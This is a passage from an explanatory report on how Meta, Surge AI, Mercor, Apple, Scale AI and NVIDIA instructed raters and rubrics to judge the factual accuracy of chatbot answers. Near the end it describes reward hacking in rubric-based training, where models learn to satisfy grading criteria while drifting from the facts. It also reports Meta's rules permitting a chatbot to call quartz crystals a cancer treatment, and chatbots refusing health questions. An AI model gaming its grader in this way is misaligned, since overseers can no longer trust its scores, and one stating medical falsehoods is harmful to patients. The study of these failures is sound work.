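This comes closer to honesty than anything Meta asked of its raters. Repeated answers give some evidence of what a model has learned, because one that gives five different years probably hasn't learned the right one. But the method misses any misconception that the passage shares, and the published steps don't specify what happens if half the answers are right. *FAITH* (2026), a later training method, addresses such mixed cases with a reward that accounts for both correctness and the model's uncertainty. It also grounds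 the answers in external knowledge.

Llama 3's fourth step is a groundedness check. If the passage came from the travel page with the mistyped date, the judge would mark the correct year, 1889, as wrong. A model that consistently answered 1889 could then learn to refuse the question, while one that had learned the typo would pass. Meta recognised that its pre-training data were not always correct or consistent, so it also collected "a limited set of labeled factuality data" on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. Meta doesn't say in the paper who labelled these data or what instructions they had. If they were contract raters, people were still making some of the hardest judgements after Meta had automated the easier ones.

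The probe moved part of the judgement of truth from raters to automatic checks, but raters still influenced what the chatbot learned about truth. Their comparisons trained the reward model, and Meta also used them to train the chatbot through direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward score. A chatbot could therefore learn from the probe to refuse a question about the lighthouse and from raters' choices to give a confident date. The paper's section on factuality doesn't measure how many false answers the probe prevented, so it's unclear which influence was stronger.

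### The 2025 content standards

The document that Reuters obtained, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity, so the quoted passages are strong evidence of the company's rules.

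In one example from the content standards, reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a chatbot could describe stage 4 colon cancer as "typically treated by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals". The standards acknowledged that this was obviously incorrect but permitted it because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

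A companion story, Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, describes two other rules related to accuracy. Chatbots could not offer definitive legal, healthcare or financial advice using phrases such as "I recommend". They could create false content if they explicitly acknowledged it was untrue. For example, Meta AI could write an article falsely alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added a disclaimer.

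The rule on labelled falsehoods makes sense for fiction and satire, because readers who know a story is invented aren't misled about the facts. It protects readers less if someone copies the article without the disclaimer. It also doesn't explain the cancer example, which had no such label. Meta's chats began with a general warning that some messages might be inaccurate, but a patient couldn't tell from it which sentence to distrust. Horwitz describes a real conversation in which the chatbot's first few messages pushed the warning off the screen.

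### Permitted answers and good answers

The standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, according to text quoted by Global News. A content rule of this kind sets a minimum that raters use to identify violations, whereas a quality guideline helps them judge which of the permitted answers is better. The table applies the reported content rules, and then Llama 2's published definition of helpfulness, to three answers about the usual treatment for stage 4 colon cancer.

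| Answer | Is it a violation? | How helpful is it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctors usually use chemotherapy, sometimes with surgery." | No | Most helpful |
| "I recommend chemotherapy." | Probably, because it gives definitive healthcare advice | Less helpful, but points to a real treatment |
| "It is typically treated with healing quartz crystals." | No | Least helpful, if the rater knows it's false |

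A rater looking for violations could therefore flag the second answer and pass the third. The same rater, asked to compare the answers for helpfulness, should rank the third last. These judgments are consistent because the two tasks measure different things. But using both tasks works only if Meta also collects the comparison, the rater recognises the falsehood, and the result affects training.

The last condition could fail under a scoring rule like Llama 2's, which ignored helpfulness for prompts tagged as risky. A question about cancer treatment might well have received that tag. If the safety raters had followed the 2025 standards, they would have passed both the chemotherapy and the quartz answers, and their judgements would not have trained the model to favour the true one. This example only illustrates the risk, because Llama 3 used a different training method and Meta has not published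 how it applied the standards to its later chatbots.

A low violation rate is equally weak evidence of accuracy. Meta tracked how often Llama 3 broke its safety policies and how often it wrongly refused a harmless request. It measured helpfulness separately. Under a policy like the 2025 standards, a chatbot that described quartz as the usual treatment without recommending anything would do well on both safety measures. Only a test of helpfulness or factual accuracy would reveal the problem.

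There is still a good reason not to make accuracy a general content rule. If every false statement were a violation, the violation rate would count the wrong year for "Moonwalker" in the Bard guidelines alongside instructions for making a bomb, and would be much less useful for deciding whether a model was safe to release. Raters would also have to research every claim in an answer before they could pass it.

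But this argument doesn't justify the cancer example. Meta could have prohibited dangerous medical falsehoods without prohibiting every wrong date. Google had done something similar for LaMDA, whose safety rules covered statements that contradicted well-established expert consensus. A rater applying that rule would have marked down the quartz answer even in a task unrelated to helpfulness.

Meta's distinction between recommending a treatment and describing one is also hard to apply consistently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that safety data from vendors could contain errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the policies were nuanced. Meta responded with AI-assisted annotation tools and more quality checks. These measures might help raters apply the rule on advice more consistently, but would not lead raters to reject the quartz answer if the policy permitted it.

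The reported passages don't show whether Meta had a separate guideline requiring accuracy, though the company did consider accuracy elsewhere, as a rating in Llama 3's quality check. The passages also don't show how often Meta's chatbots gave answers like the one about quartz. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study in which chatbots refused only two of 250 health questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI. One was to a question about alternative cancer treatments, so on that question, at least, the product was more cautious than the standards required.

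### What Meta changed

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages on romantic conversations with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and said the company was revising the standards. When Reuters published its stories, Meta still had not changed the provisions that allowed false information, and it declined to provide the updated document.

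The standards applied to contractors as well as staff, but the Reuters stories don't name the vendors. Smith (2025) reports that Meta hired contract workers through Alignerr and Scale AI's platform Outlier to review people's conversations with its chatbots. That account is about privacy and doesn't establish which accuracy rules the workers followed.

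## Rating manuals and source lists at Surge AI, Mercor and an Apple vendor

Meta wrote its own content standards, but data vendors also write rules for raters. In July 2025 reporters described two documents that Surge AI had left open to anyone with the link. Mercor, a platform that recruits professionals for AI projects, publishes sample guidelines for its customers. A manual that Apple wrote for its vendors leaked in April 2025. The reports don't tie any of these documents to a Google or Meta chatbot, although Google is one of Surge's clients. They are useful for comparison because they cover some points that the Google and Meta documents leave open, such as how much a small error should lower the rating of an otherwise good answer.

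### Surge AI's safety guide

Surge recruits raters through DataAnnotation.Tech, a subsidiary. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page guide titled "Updated Safety Guidance", which Surge last updated on 16 July 2024. Most of the changes let chatbots do more. Surge warned workers that they might be misreading the rules or overthinking if they were marking answers unsafe that seemed fine to them personally.

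Surge was much stricter about medicine, telling workers that "medical advice is always prohibited/never allowed". If a user asked for it, the chatbot was to give a "punt disclaimer", such as "I am not able to provide medical advice, please consult a healthcare professional".

Like Llama 2's category for unqualified advice, this rule lets a rater who knows no cardiology reject the dangerous "yes" in the earlier example about replacing warfarin with dabigatran. But a correct "no" also breaks the rule if it amounts to advice. Only the refusal passes, and it makes no medical claim that could be true or false.

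On science and medicine in general, Surge stressed professional expertise and consensus. Of the reported passages, this comes closest to a standard of accuracy. A rater who knew or looked up what doctors think could use it to reject the claim that doctors treat colon cancer with quartz crystals, a claim that Meta's 2025 standards permitted.

Elsewhere, the guide separated safety from truth by requiring raters to mark claims that AI was taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", whether or not they believed them. Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that leaving out this danger reflected a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. He may be right, but the label could also just mean that such claims belonged to another task.

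Surge took the guide offline after Inc. contacted the company. A spokesperson called the guide "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". It had been updated only a year earlier, so "several years old" seems inaccurate unless Surge meant the original version. The guide may have been for internal research, since research projects also use contract workers, but Inc. presents it as instructions for people training chatbots. Inc. doesn't connect it to a particular client's model.

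### Which websites workers could use

The other document was a spreadsheet of websites for workers fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude models. Price (2025), in *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI*, quotes Business Insider's report that the spreadsheet permitted more than 120 sites, including Harvard, the Mayo Clinic, Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine. It barred more than 50 others, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. These included The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

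A list like this makes no difference for facts that appear everywhere. A worker can confirm on many permitted sites that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. But suppose The Wall Street Journal reveals that a company hid the results of a safety test, and no permitted site has covered the story. A worker writing an answer about the company has to leave the finding out or include it without an approved source.

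The effect would be larger if workers also had to use the list when judging answers. They wouldn't be able to confirm a true statement about the hidden test, and they would have to mark it wrong under a rule like the one for FACTS Parametric, which treated unsupported claims as inaccurate. But according to Tom's Guide, the list covered the sources workers used to write prompts and answers, so they may have been free to check facts elsewhere.

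A good source list can also make answers more accurate. A worker with no medical training researching dabigatran is better off starting with the National Institutes of Health, another permitted site, than with a forum.

Tom's Guide says licensing or copyright is the most likely reason for the choice of sources, and mentions that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its use of data. Concern about quality would explain the ban on Reddit, where anyone can post, but little else on the lists. It is hard to see how a standard of accuracy would allow Harvard and Cambridge University Press but exclude Stanford and Wiley.

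The legal explanation doesn't fully fit either. Many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content, and the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on theirs. Whoever made the list evidently didn't limit it to sites that had given permission. They may have excluded sites whose owners they thought were likely to object, which would explain the exclusion of two large newspapers better than that of Stanford. Copyright does affect raters' rules elsewhere. Apple asked its contractors to flag content that appeared to be based on copyrighted material, according to AppleInsider.

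Anthropic told Business Insider that it had not known about the spreadsheet and that Surge had created it. Surge declined to comment on this point. If Anthropic is right, Surge decided without Anthropic's knowledge which sources its workers could rely on for Claude's training examples.

### Mercor's sample guidelines

Mercor's guidelines are templates for customers to adapt, so they show what the vendor recommends but don't prove what any rater had to do. Its *Example RLHF guidelines* are for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which includes training on preference comparisons. Under these guidelines, annotators write a prompt in their own area of expertise, then rank the model's answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order".

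Accuracy here means more than truthfulness. An accurate answer contains accurate information, doesn't mislead the user and includes all relevant information. A short, entirely true answer can therefore lose points for leaving something out, and may look less accurate than a longer answer with one false detail.

Helpfulness, which comes first, means following the user's instructions and helping with the task. If a user asks for a lively paragraph on when the Eiffel Tower opened, an answer that wrongly says 1899 but includes pleasant lines about the ironwork follows the instruction, while a correct one-sentence answer doesn't. A rater who applied the order strictly could rank the false answer first.

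Mercor gives an unusual example in which a rater prefers a more accurate but somewhat harmful answer to a safer, less accurate one. The rater has to explain the trade-off in writing, so a customer can find out whether raters chose an answer for its accuracy.

Mercor also advises annotators to write open-ended prompts and to avoid yes/no questions and very specific ones. The advice suits a customer who wants detailed answers, but specific questions are the easiest to check, and detailed answers contain more claims that could be wrong.

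Another template, in Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, is for reviewing examples that annotators have written. Unlike the published criteria for Llama 2's reviewers, it includes factual accuracy, and there are three grades:

- "Major error(s)" means significant inaccuracies or false information.
- "Minor error(s)" means inaccuracies that don't significantly affect the overall message, or a failure to correct a factual error in the prompt.
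- "Perfect" means no inaccuracies, with any factual error in the prompt corrected.

The wrong date for "Moonwalker" in an answer about who Michael Jackson was would be a minor error, as in Google's Bard guidelines. One of Mercor's suggested rules for the final decision is to reject any example with a major error. Under that rule, an example with the wrong film date could go into the training data, and the chatbot would learn to imitate it.

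The rule on errors in prompts covers problems that raters would miss if they checked only the answer. If a user writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and asks how tall it is, the reply "330 metres" is true, but Mercor would count it as a minor error to leave the wrong year uncorrected.

For unclear cases, Mercor recommends a shared spreadsheet called a clarification tracker. Annotators add their questions, vendor and customer leads discuss them, and the answers go into the next version of the instructions. Common questions also go into an FAQ. Mercor warns against leaving decisions in a chat channel, where newcomers won't find them, and recommends recording which version of the instructions applied to each task. Such records would let Google separate Gemini ratings made before it changed the skip rule in December 2024 from those made after.

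This procedure settles what an instruction means, but not factual questions such as whether a particular drug dose is right. The sample guidelines let annotators use outside sources if they paraphrase them. The guidelines don't require a source for each fact and have no rule for skipping subjects the annotator doesn't know.

### Apple's grades for truthfulness

Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a confidential 170-page manual for people who rate a digital assistant's answers, titled "Preference Ranking V3.3 Vendor" and dated 27 January 2025. The outlet got the manual from an anonymous source it had vetted, and Apple did not respond to questions. An earlier version that was already on the open web provides some independent support. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025), Apple released that version, 3.1,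 in September 2024, and version 3.3 made no huge changes to it.

Apple's definition of truthfulness has two parts, factual correctness and groundedness. An answer must be factually correct, meaning a rater can verify it through a search or common sources. Raters must treat a claim they can't verify as untruthful, as with FACTS Parametric. Groundedness means that if the user has supplied a text, the answer must also rely only on that text. If a user pastes in the travel page with the mistyped year and asks when the tower opened, Apple would rate the answer 1889 "not truthful" because that year comes from outside the page.

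The table applies the three grades to a user who asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and supplies no text.

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Everything is correct and on topic | "It opened in 1889." |
| Partially truthful | The main answer is right, but a supporting detail or the reasoning is wrong | "It opened in 1889, after five years of construction." |
| Not truthful | Key facts are wrong or made up, or the answer misinterprets the supplied text | "It opened in 1899." |

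Construction took just over two years. Raters also score how satisfying each answer is, from "highly unsatisfying" to "highly satisfying". Suppose the partially truthful answer continues with the pleasant paragraph about ironwork, and the rater prefers it to the plain first answer. If the rater tries to give the partially truthful answer the top score, the rating tool shows an error and blocks the submission because the answer isn't fully truthful. That answer can get at most "slightly satisfying", while the plain answer can still get the top score.

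The rater then compares the two answers. Truthful and safe answers should always rank above misleading or harmful ones, however eloquent, so the rater should prefer the plain answer. How strong that preference should be is less clear, because Apple gives greater truthfulness as a reason to choose "better" and fewer errors as a reason to choose "slightly better", and both reasons apply here. The difference would matter to a developer that discards slight preferences, as Meta did for Llama 3. Raters can also choose "same" if the answers are equally strong or equally weak.

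Safety is a separate requirement, so a harmful answer fails even if it is true and useful. Harm includes disinformation with real-world effects, such as medical or financial lies. Search Engine Land also reports that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better. This is consistent with the priority on truth if both answers are true, but not if the kinder one contains a false reassurance.

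Apple set a specific penalty for a small error, and its software enforced it. But the software would still accept the top score from a rater who didn't look up how long construction took.

Raters may not have used this version for long. In September 2025 the vendor Transperfect said it had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines over the previous year, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. Apple confirmed that outside vendors evaluate its models. Search Engine Land doesn't name the vendor that received version 3.3.

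### Experts write the facts, and a model checks them

All these manuals leave each rater to find out whether a claim is true. A newer method splits the job in two. An expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria for answers to one particular prompt, and a language model then marks each answer against it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the usual formula for the score:

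score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Weights can be negative for things an answer should avoid. A developer can use the score to compare models or as a reward in training, where it replaces the score from a reward model.

*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor used the method for a benchmark of professional work. Mercor recruited 137 bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors, with an average of more than seven years' experience, after an interview and a paid test in writing prompts and rubrics. In one case, the task is to calculate the returns on the planned purchase of a heating and cooling wholesaler. Under the first criterion, the answer must give an annual return to investors of 29.79%, though anything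 from 29.49% to 30.09% is accepted.

The expert had to state that figure only once. Mercor had ten models answer each case eight times, and the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the figure with all 80 answers. The full benchmark has 400 cases with almost 15 criteria each, or about 5,900 criteria in total. The grader used them to reach some 474,000 verdicts.

This removes much of the cost that had led Google and Meta to reserve careful checking for small evaluations. Mercor estimates that a professional would need 2.7 hours on average to do one of these tasks. A developer can pay for that work once, but none would pay for it every time it wanted an answer rated. The grader can check whether 29.6% is in the accepted range without knowing finance. The expert also decides in advance how large an error is tolerable, whereas Bard's raters had to judge which errors were minor as they worked.

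Doctors wrote an average of 18 criteria for each of the benchmark's 100 medical cases, so a model has to answer medical questions to do well. Under Surge's guide, the right response to a request for medical advice would have been to refuse. Like the list of websites, the benchmark limits what experts can use as evidence, but here the reason is documented. Bencheck and colleagues prohibited sources with restrictive licences or paywalls, and experts created their own documents if they found nothing suitable.

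Rubrics are also easier for outsiders to inspect than raters' choices. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) published all 480 tasks of a later Mercor benchmark with their rubrics and model solutions, so anyone can read what counted as correct. GlobalLogic's automatic rater, by contrast, apparently learned from people's ratings, which don't necessarily record the facts behind them.

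The method works only if the expert writes the fact down. A grader can easily check "States that the tower opened in 1889", but with "Gives the correct year" it has to rely on its own knowledge, like a human rater who doesn't search. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), the grader could use only the criterion and the answer, and its verdicts differed systematically from the experts' when a criterion left cultural knowledge implicit. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) classes terms like "credible" and "good sources" as faults unless the rubric ties them to something objective.

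If an expert puts the wrong figure in a rubric criterion, the grader fails every correct answer. Mercor had reviewers approve each rubric, which should catch some of these mistakes, but the expert may not still be on the project to correct the rest. A screenwriter named Fowler, whose account Longreads excerpts, wrote rubrics and waited in a 24-hour video call to discuss tasks with a reviewer. Between February and April 2026, Fowler worked on seven projects across four platforms, and every project ended abruptly.

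### Errors the expert did not foresee

A rubric can't penalise an error its author never thought of. Farrow, Li and colleagues tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) by planting a single error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, in otherwise unchanged medical answers. They scored both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks, and the most common result was a tie.

Each pair counted as 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the version with the error scored higher. An average of 0.5 is no better than chance. Clinicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, which had the highest average of the three benchmarks at 0.599. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Wrong doses were among the errors its rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed strongly that wrong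 doses could change a patient's treatment.

Rubrics did much better when they contained the relevant fact. In a separate test that paired correct medical answers with false ones, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

The errors were artificial, and a real chatbot may make different ones. But the reason for the ties applies to any fixed list. Its author can foresee that an answer might recommend the wrong treatment, but can't list every wrong number that might appear beside the right one.

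Adding up scores can also rank a dangerous answer above a safer one. Suppose a rubric for the question about dabigatran gives 4 points for warning against the switch and 2 points each for explaining warfarin's blood tests, telling the patient to see a cardiologist and setting out clear steps. An answer that gives only the warning scores 4/10, or 0.4. One that recommends the fatal switch but does everything else scores 0.6. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this kind of compensation, in which an answer that misses a critical criterion regains the reward by meeting easier ones. A criterion worth −6 for recommending the switch would bring the dangerous answer down to 0, but only if the expert thinks to include it.

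Training makes these gaps more serious because it pushes a model towards whatever scores well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. Strong graders preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised irrelevance or drifting from the facts. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-curated criteria improved style, phrasing and format the most, and some factual criteria remained unmet.

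One remedy is to search for evidence on each claim, as LaMDA's evaluators did. Farrow and colleagues had a model do this for 380 of the tied pairs. It caught about 78% of the planted errors but also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified the originals. When the team added a criterion against invented evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of the fabrications but often flagged real studies too, particularly those published after its training data ended.

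Developers can also have models write the criteria instead of experts. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) prompts a model to act as a senior expert and write criteria that give the highest weight to factual errors and other serious failings. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on reference answers from existing medical and scientific datasets, and the researchers used these criteria directly as the training reward. This is much cheaper than hiring doctors, but the criteria can repeat any mistake in the reference answer. If that answer dates the Eiffel Tower to 1899, the rubric may require 1899, and training will then penalise the chatbot for giving the right year.

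## Scale AI: rewriting Bard's answers and scoring correctness for NVIDIA

A wrong reference answer can also mislead people who correct a chatbot by hand. When Google's chatbot was called Bard, contractors at Scale AI rewrote its answers, using ChatGPT's for comparison. Scale AI's raters also scored answers for NVIDIA, which designs AI chips and trains its own language models. The Bard instructions became public because Scale AI had left them unprotected online. NVIDIA published its guidelines with the finished data.

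### The documents Scale AI left open

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. It reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). At least seven were confidential manuals for Google's project. They described weaknesses in Bard, such as difficulty with complex questions, and explained how contractors should address them. The Meta files concerned speech, including standards for how expressive a chatbot should sound, so they add little to what is known about Meta's rules on truth.

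Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, so a stranger could have changed a rule before raters applied it. Nobody has reported that this happened. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. Google declined to comment.

### ChatGPT as the standard for Bard

Rollet (2025) covered the Bard project for Business Insider in *Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT*, under a headline that included "Make it BETTER than GPT". According to Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework*, contractors generated thousands of answers with ChatGPT, compared them with Bard's and used them to bring Bard's up to at least the same standard. Scale AI's managers thought ChatGPT's answers were more effective, with better formatting and interesting facts. The goal was to beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and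 a 15% bonus was on offer.

Better formatting doesn't make an answer more accurate, and an interesting fact improves it only if the fact is true. Neither Ticong nor Windows Central mentions a rule requiring contractors to check what they took from ChatGPT. Suppose Bard correctly says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, while ChatGPT says 1899 and adds a lively paragraph about the ironwork. A contractor who treats ChatGPT's answer as the standard may copy the paragraph and change the year to 1899. Supervised fine-tuning on the result would then teach Bard the wrong year.

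Comparing Bard's answer with ChatGPT's can still help a careful contractor. If the chatbots give different years, at least one is wrong, and the contractor knows which fact to look up. But if both give the same wrong year, the comparison won't reveal the mistake. Chatbots that learned from much the same web pages are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

GPT-4 was also unreliable on harder questions. It served as the judge on MT Bench, which tests chatbots on 80 two-part questions, and its own answers were the reference for 30 of them, in maths, coding and reasoning. When Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, checked these reference answers for NVIDIA, they found that 13 were wrong. The answers came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Bard's contractors might have been trying to beat. Wang and colleagues switched to a newer version and checked its answers by hand, regenerating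 them up to 50 times until they were right. GPT-4 would have made fewer mistakes on simple factual questions, but a contractor without the relevant expertise would have had no way to tell which answers were right.

Scale AI and Google have both denied using ChatGPT to train models. Google had already told The Verge in 2023 that Bard "is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT", according to Android Central's *Former Google AI engineer claims Bard was trained using ChatGPT*. (ShareGPT is a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations.) Google was responding to an earlier allegation by a former Google engineer, not to the documents from Scale AI.

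The denials may be true if they mean that nobody fed ChatGPT's answers directly into training. But a contractor who rewrites Bard's answer after reading ChatGPT's can repeat its claims, including false ones, in new words. OpenAI's terms were broader than the denials. *HELPSTEER*, the paper on NVIDIA's first dataset, notes that they barred customers from using OpenAI's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). NVIDIA's researchers were more cautious, taking more than 95% of the prompts for HelpSteer2 from ShareGPT but discarding ChatGPT's replies.

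### Spam on a project for experts

ChatGPT's text also entered the Google work without approval. In 2025, Inc. reported on internal documents from "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that was supposed to employ specialists to train Google's AI. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents cover March 2023 to April 2024 and describe a large amount of spam, defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

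Many of the contractors lacked the degrees the work required. A former manager who reviewed submissions told Inc. that nobody verified qualifications, and that Scale AI's allocation team had once sent 800 spammers to the manager's team. Many spammers got paid anyway, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to check for AI-written text with ZeroGPT, a detection tool.

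Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents and the former workers' accounts leave little doubt that there was a lot of spam, but they don't establish how much reached Google. If the safeguards missed some of it, Google may have unknowingly received ChatGPT text it didn't want. A contractor told to match ChatGPT could also meet that standard exactly just by pasting in its answer.

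The exposed files included spreadsheets in which Scale AI labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and others that named people "mistakenly banned", Ticong reports. Such labels are of little use if an account has changed hands. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a WhatsApp group whose organiser claimed to have verified accounts for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, though the group had no apparent official connection to the company. Anyone who bought such an account could work under the name of a person who had passed the checks.

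Other Outlier contributors told Nieman Lab that they spent much of their time checking facts and identifying hallucinations. One who rated Meta AI's answers looked up claims about science and maths. The spam problem has also occurred outside Scale AI and after 2023. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do the training work.

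### What NVIDIA asked raters to score

For its HelpSteer datasets, NVIDIA had Scale AI's raters give each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A correct answer had to be "based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes" and cover everything the instruction required. The table condenses NVIDIA's correctness scale and adds invented answers to the question of when the Eiffel Tower opened.

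| Score | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Completely correct, with no necessary details missing | "It opened in 1889." |
| 3 | Mostly correct, with a little missing but nothing misleading or made up | "It opened in the late 1880s." |
| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information, possibly with minor hallucinations | "It opened in 1889, after five years of construction." |
| 1 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete | "It's an iron tower that opened in 1899." |
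| 0 | Completely incorrect | "It opened in 1899." |

The scale is strict about small errors if read literally. A score of 3 allows missing information but no hallucinations, so the answer about Michael Jackson with the wrong date for "Moonwalker" could score at most 2. Google had called that error minor in its guidelines for Bard raters at Appen and Accenture.

An answer can also lose points for what it omits, as with accuracy in Mercor's guidelines. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the user asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light and eye damage. The chatbot only repeats the passage's opening statement that blue light is naturally present in light, including sunlight. Nothing in the answer is false, but it gets a 1 for correctness because it leaves out almost everything else in the passage.

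For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA added separate checkboxes for answers that contained incorrect information, contained irrelevant information or lacked key information. Raters could also mark prompts that rested on a false premise. They were supposed to give a higher score to an answer that declined because the model had no internet access than to one that made up facts.

Raters also recorded how confident they were in their correctness score. They were to choose "Not confident/Unsure" when they were "unable to verify the correctness of key information". This label is less ambiguous than Llama 2's "negligibly better/unsure". But the paper doesn't describe any use of these confidence ratings. The reward model learned to predict only the five scores, so a 4 for correctness presumably counted the same whether or not the rater was confident in it.

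NVIDIA tried to filter out tasks that required coding because the raters lacked the expertise, and raters had to skip any that remained. The guidelines made no similar exception for medicine. One example is a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema. An answer that blames a tainted body and soul gets a 0 for correctness, a score raters could give without medical training. Another answer, which gets a 3, lists about 20 treatments, including several creams and supplements, and judging whether each one works is much harder.

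### Who scored the answers, and which scores NVIDIA kept

About 200 raters in the United States worked on the first HelpSteer dataset. They had to pass preliminary assignments, including an English assessment, and then a training course that ended with a test of 35 sample answers. One rater scored each answer, and at least two people at Scale AI reviewed each rating. NVIDIA made its own checks before settling on 37,120 scored answers.

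HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 US raters, with at least three scoring each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored the answer. NVIDIA kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely. Scale AI removed ratings from raters it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. NVIDIA then dropped both answers to a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either still differed by more than 2 points. Together, the two companies discarded about half of the ratings, leaving 21,362 scored answers to 10,681 prompts.

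The next table shows how closely the raters agreed, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A 4-point difference between two scores counts 16 times as much as a 1-point difference.

| Stage | Correctness | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Coherence | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.342 | 0.169 | 0.293 |
| After improvements | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.536 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
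| After final filtering | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.548 | 0.428 | 0.427 |

Raters agreed on correctness slightly more than on helpfulness, and much more than on the other qualities. Part of the improvement in agreement came from clearer guidelines, since NVIDIA and Scale AI settled questions such as how to score helpfulness when a prompt was unclear. Part also came from the filtering, because removing the ratings that disagree most raises agreement among the rest even if nobody judges better.

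These safeguards are far more thorough than those former workers described on the Google programme, although the same vendor supplied workers for both and the first HelpSteer project overlapped with Google's. The accounts come from a satisfied customer and from former contractors, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Still, it fits Meta's observation that data from different vendors led to different results, and suggests that projects at a single vendor can also vary. NVIDIA's experience also gives an idea of how hard it was to get good data, since even a project with trained raters and repeated reviews lost half its ratings.

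### What a separate score makes possible

Unlike a single preference, separate scores let a developer look at correctness by itself and decide how much it should count. For one reward model, Wang and colleagues combined the predicted scores as follows:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose the plain answer with the year 1889 gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence. The 1899 answer with the pleasant paragraph gets 4, 1 and 4. Helpfulness alone would favour the false answer, but the combined scores are 6.95 for the true answer and 5.2 for the false one. If the raters missed the mistake and gave the false answer 4 for correctness, it would score 7.6, more than the true answer.

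Scores for correctness and helpfulness usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.94 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more to helpfulness in HelpSteer2 because almost all its answers were coherent. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2.

That is plausible, but there are other reasons the two scores might match so closely. The definition of correctness includes completing the task, which is also much of what makes an answer helpful. The same rater gave both scores, and a rater who liked an answer may have been generous with both. The high correlation also limits how much a second score can add. NVIDIA's best reward model picked the better answer 92.0% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench, the highest score on the main leaderboard in June 2024. Using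 only its helpfulness score would have lowered that result by just one percentage point.

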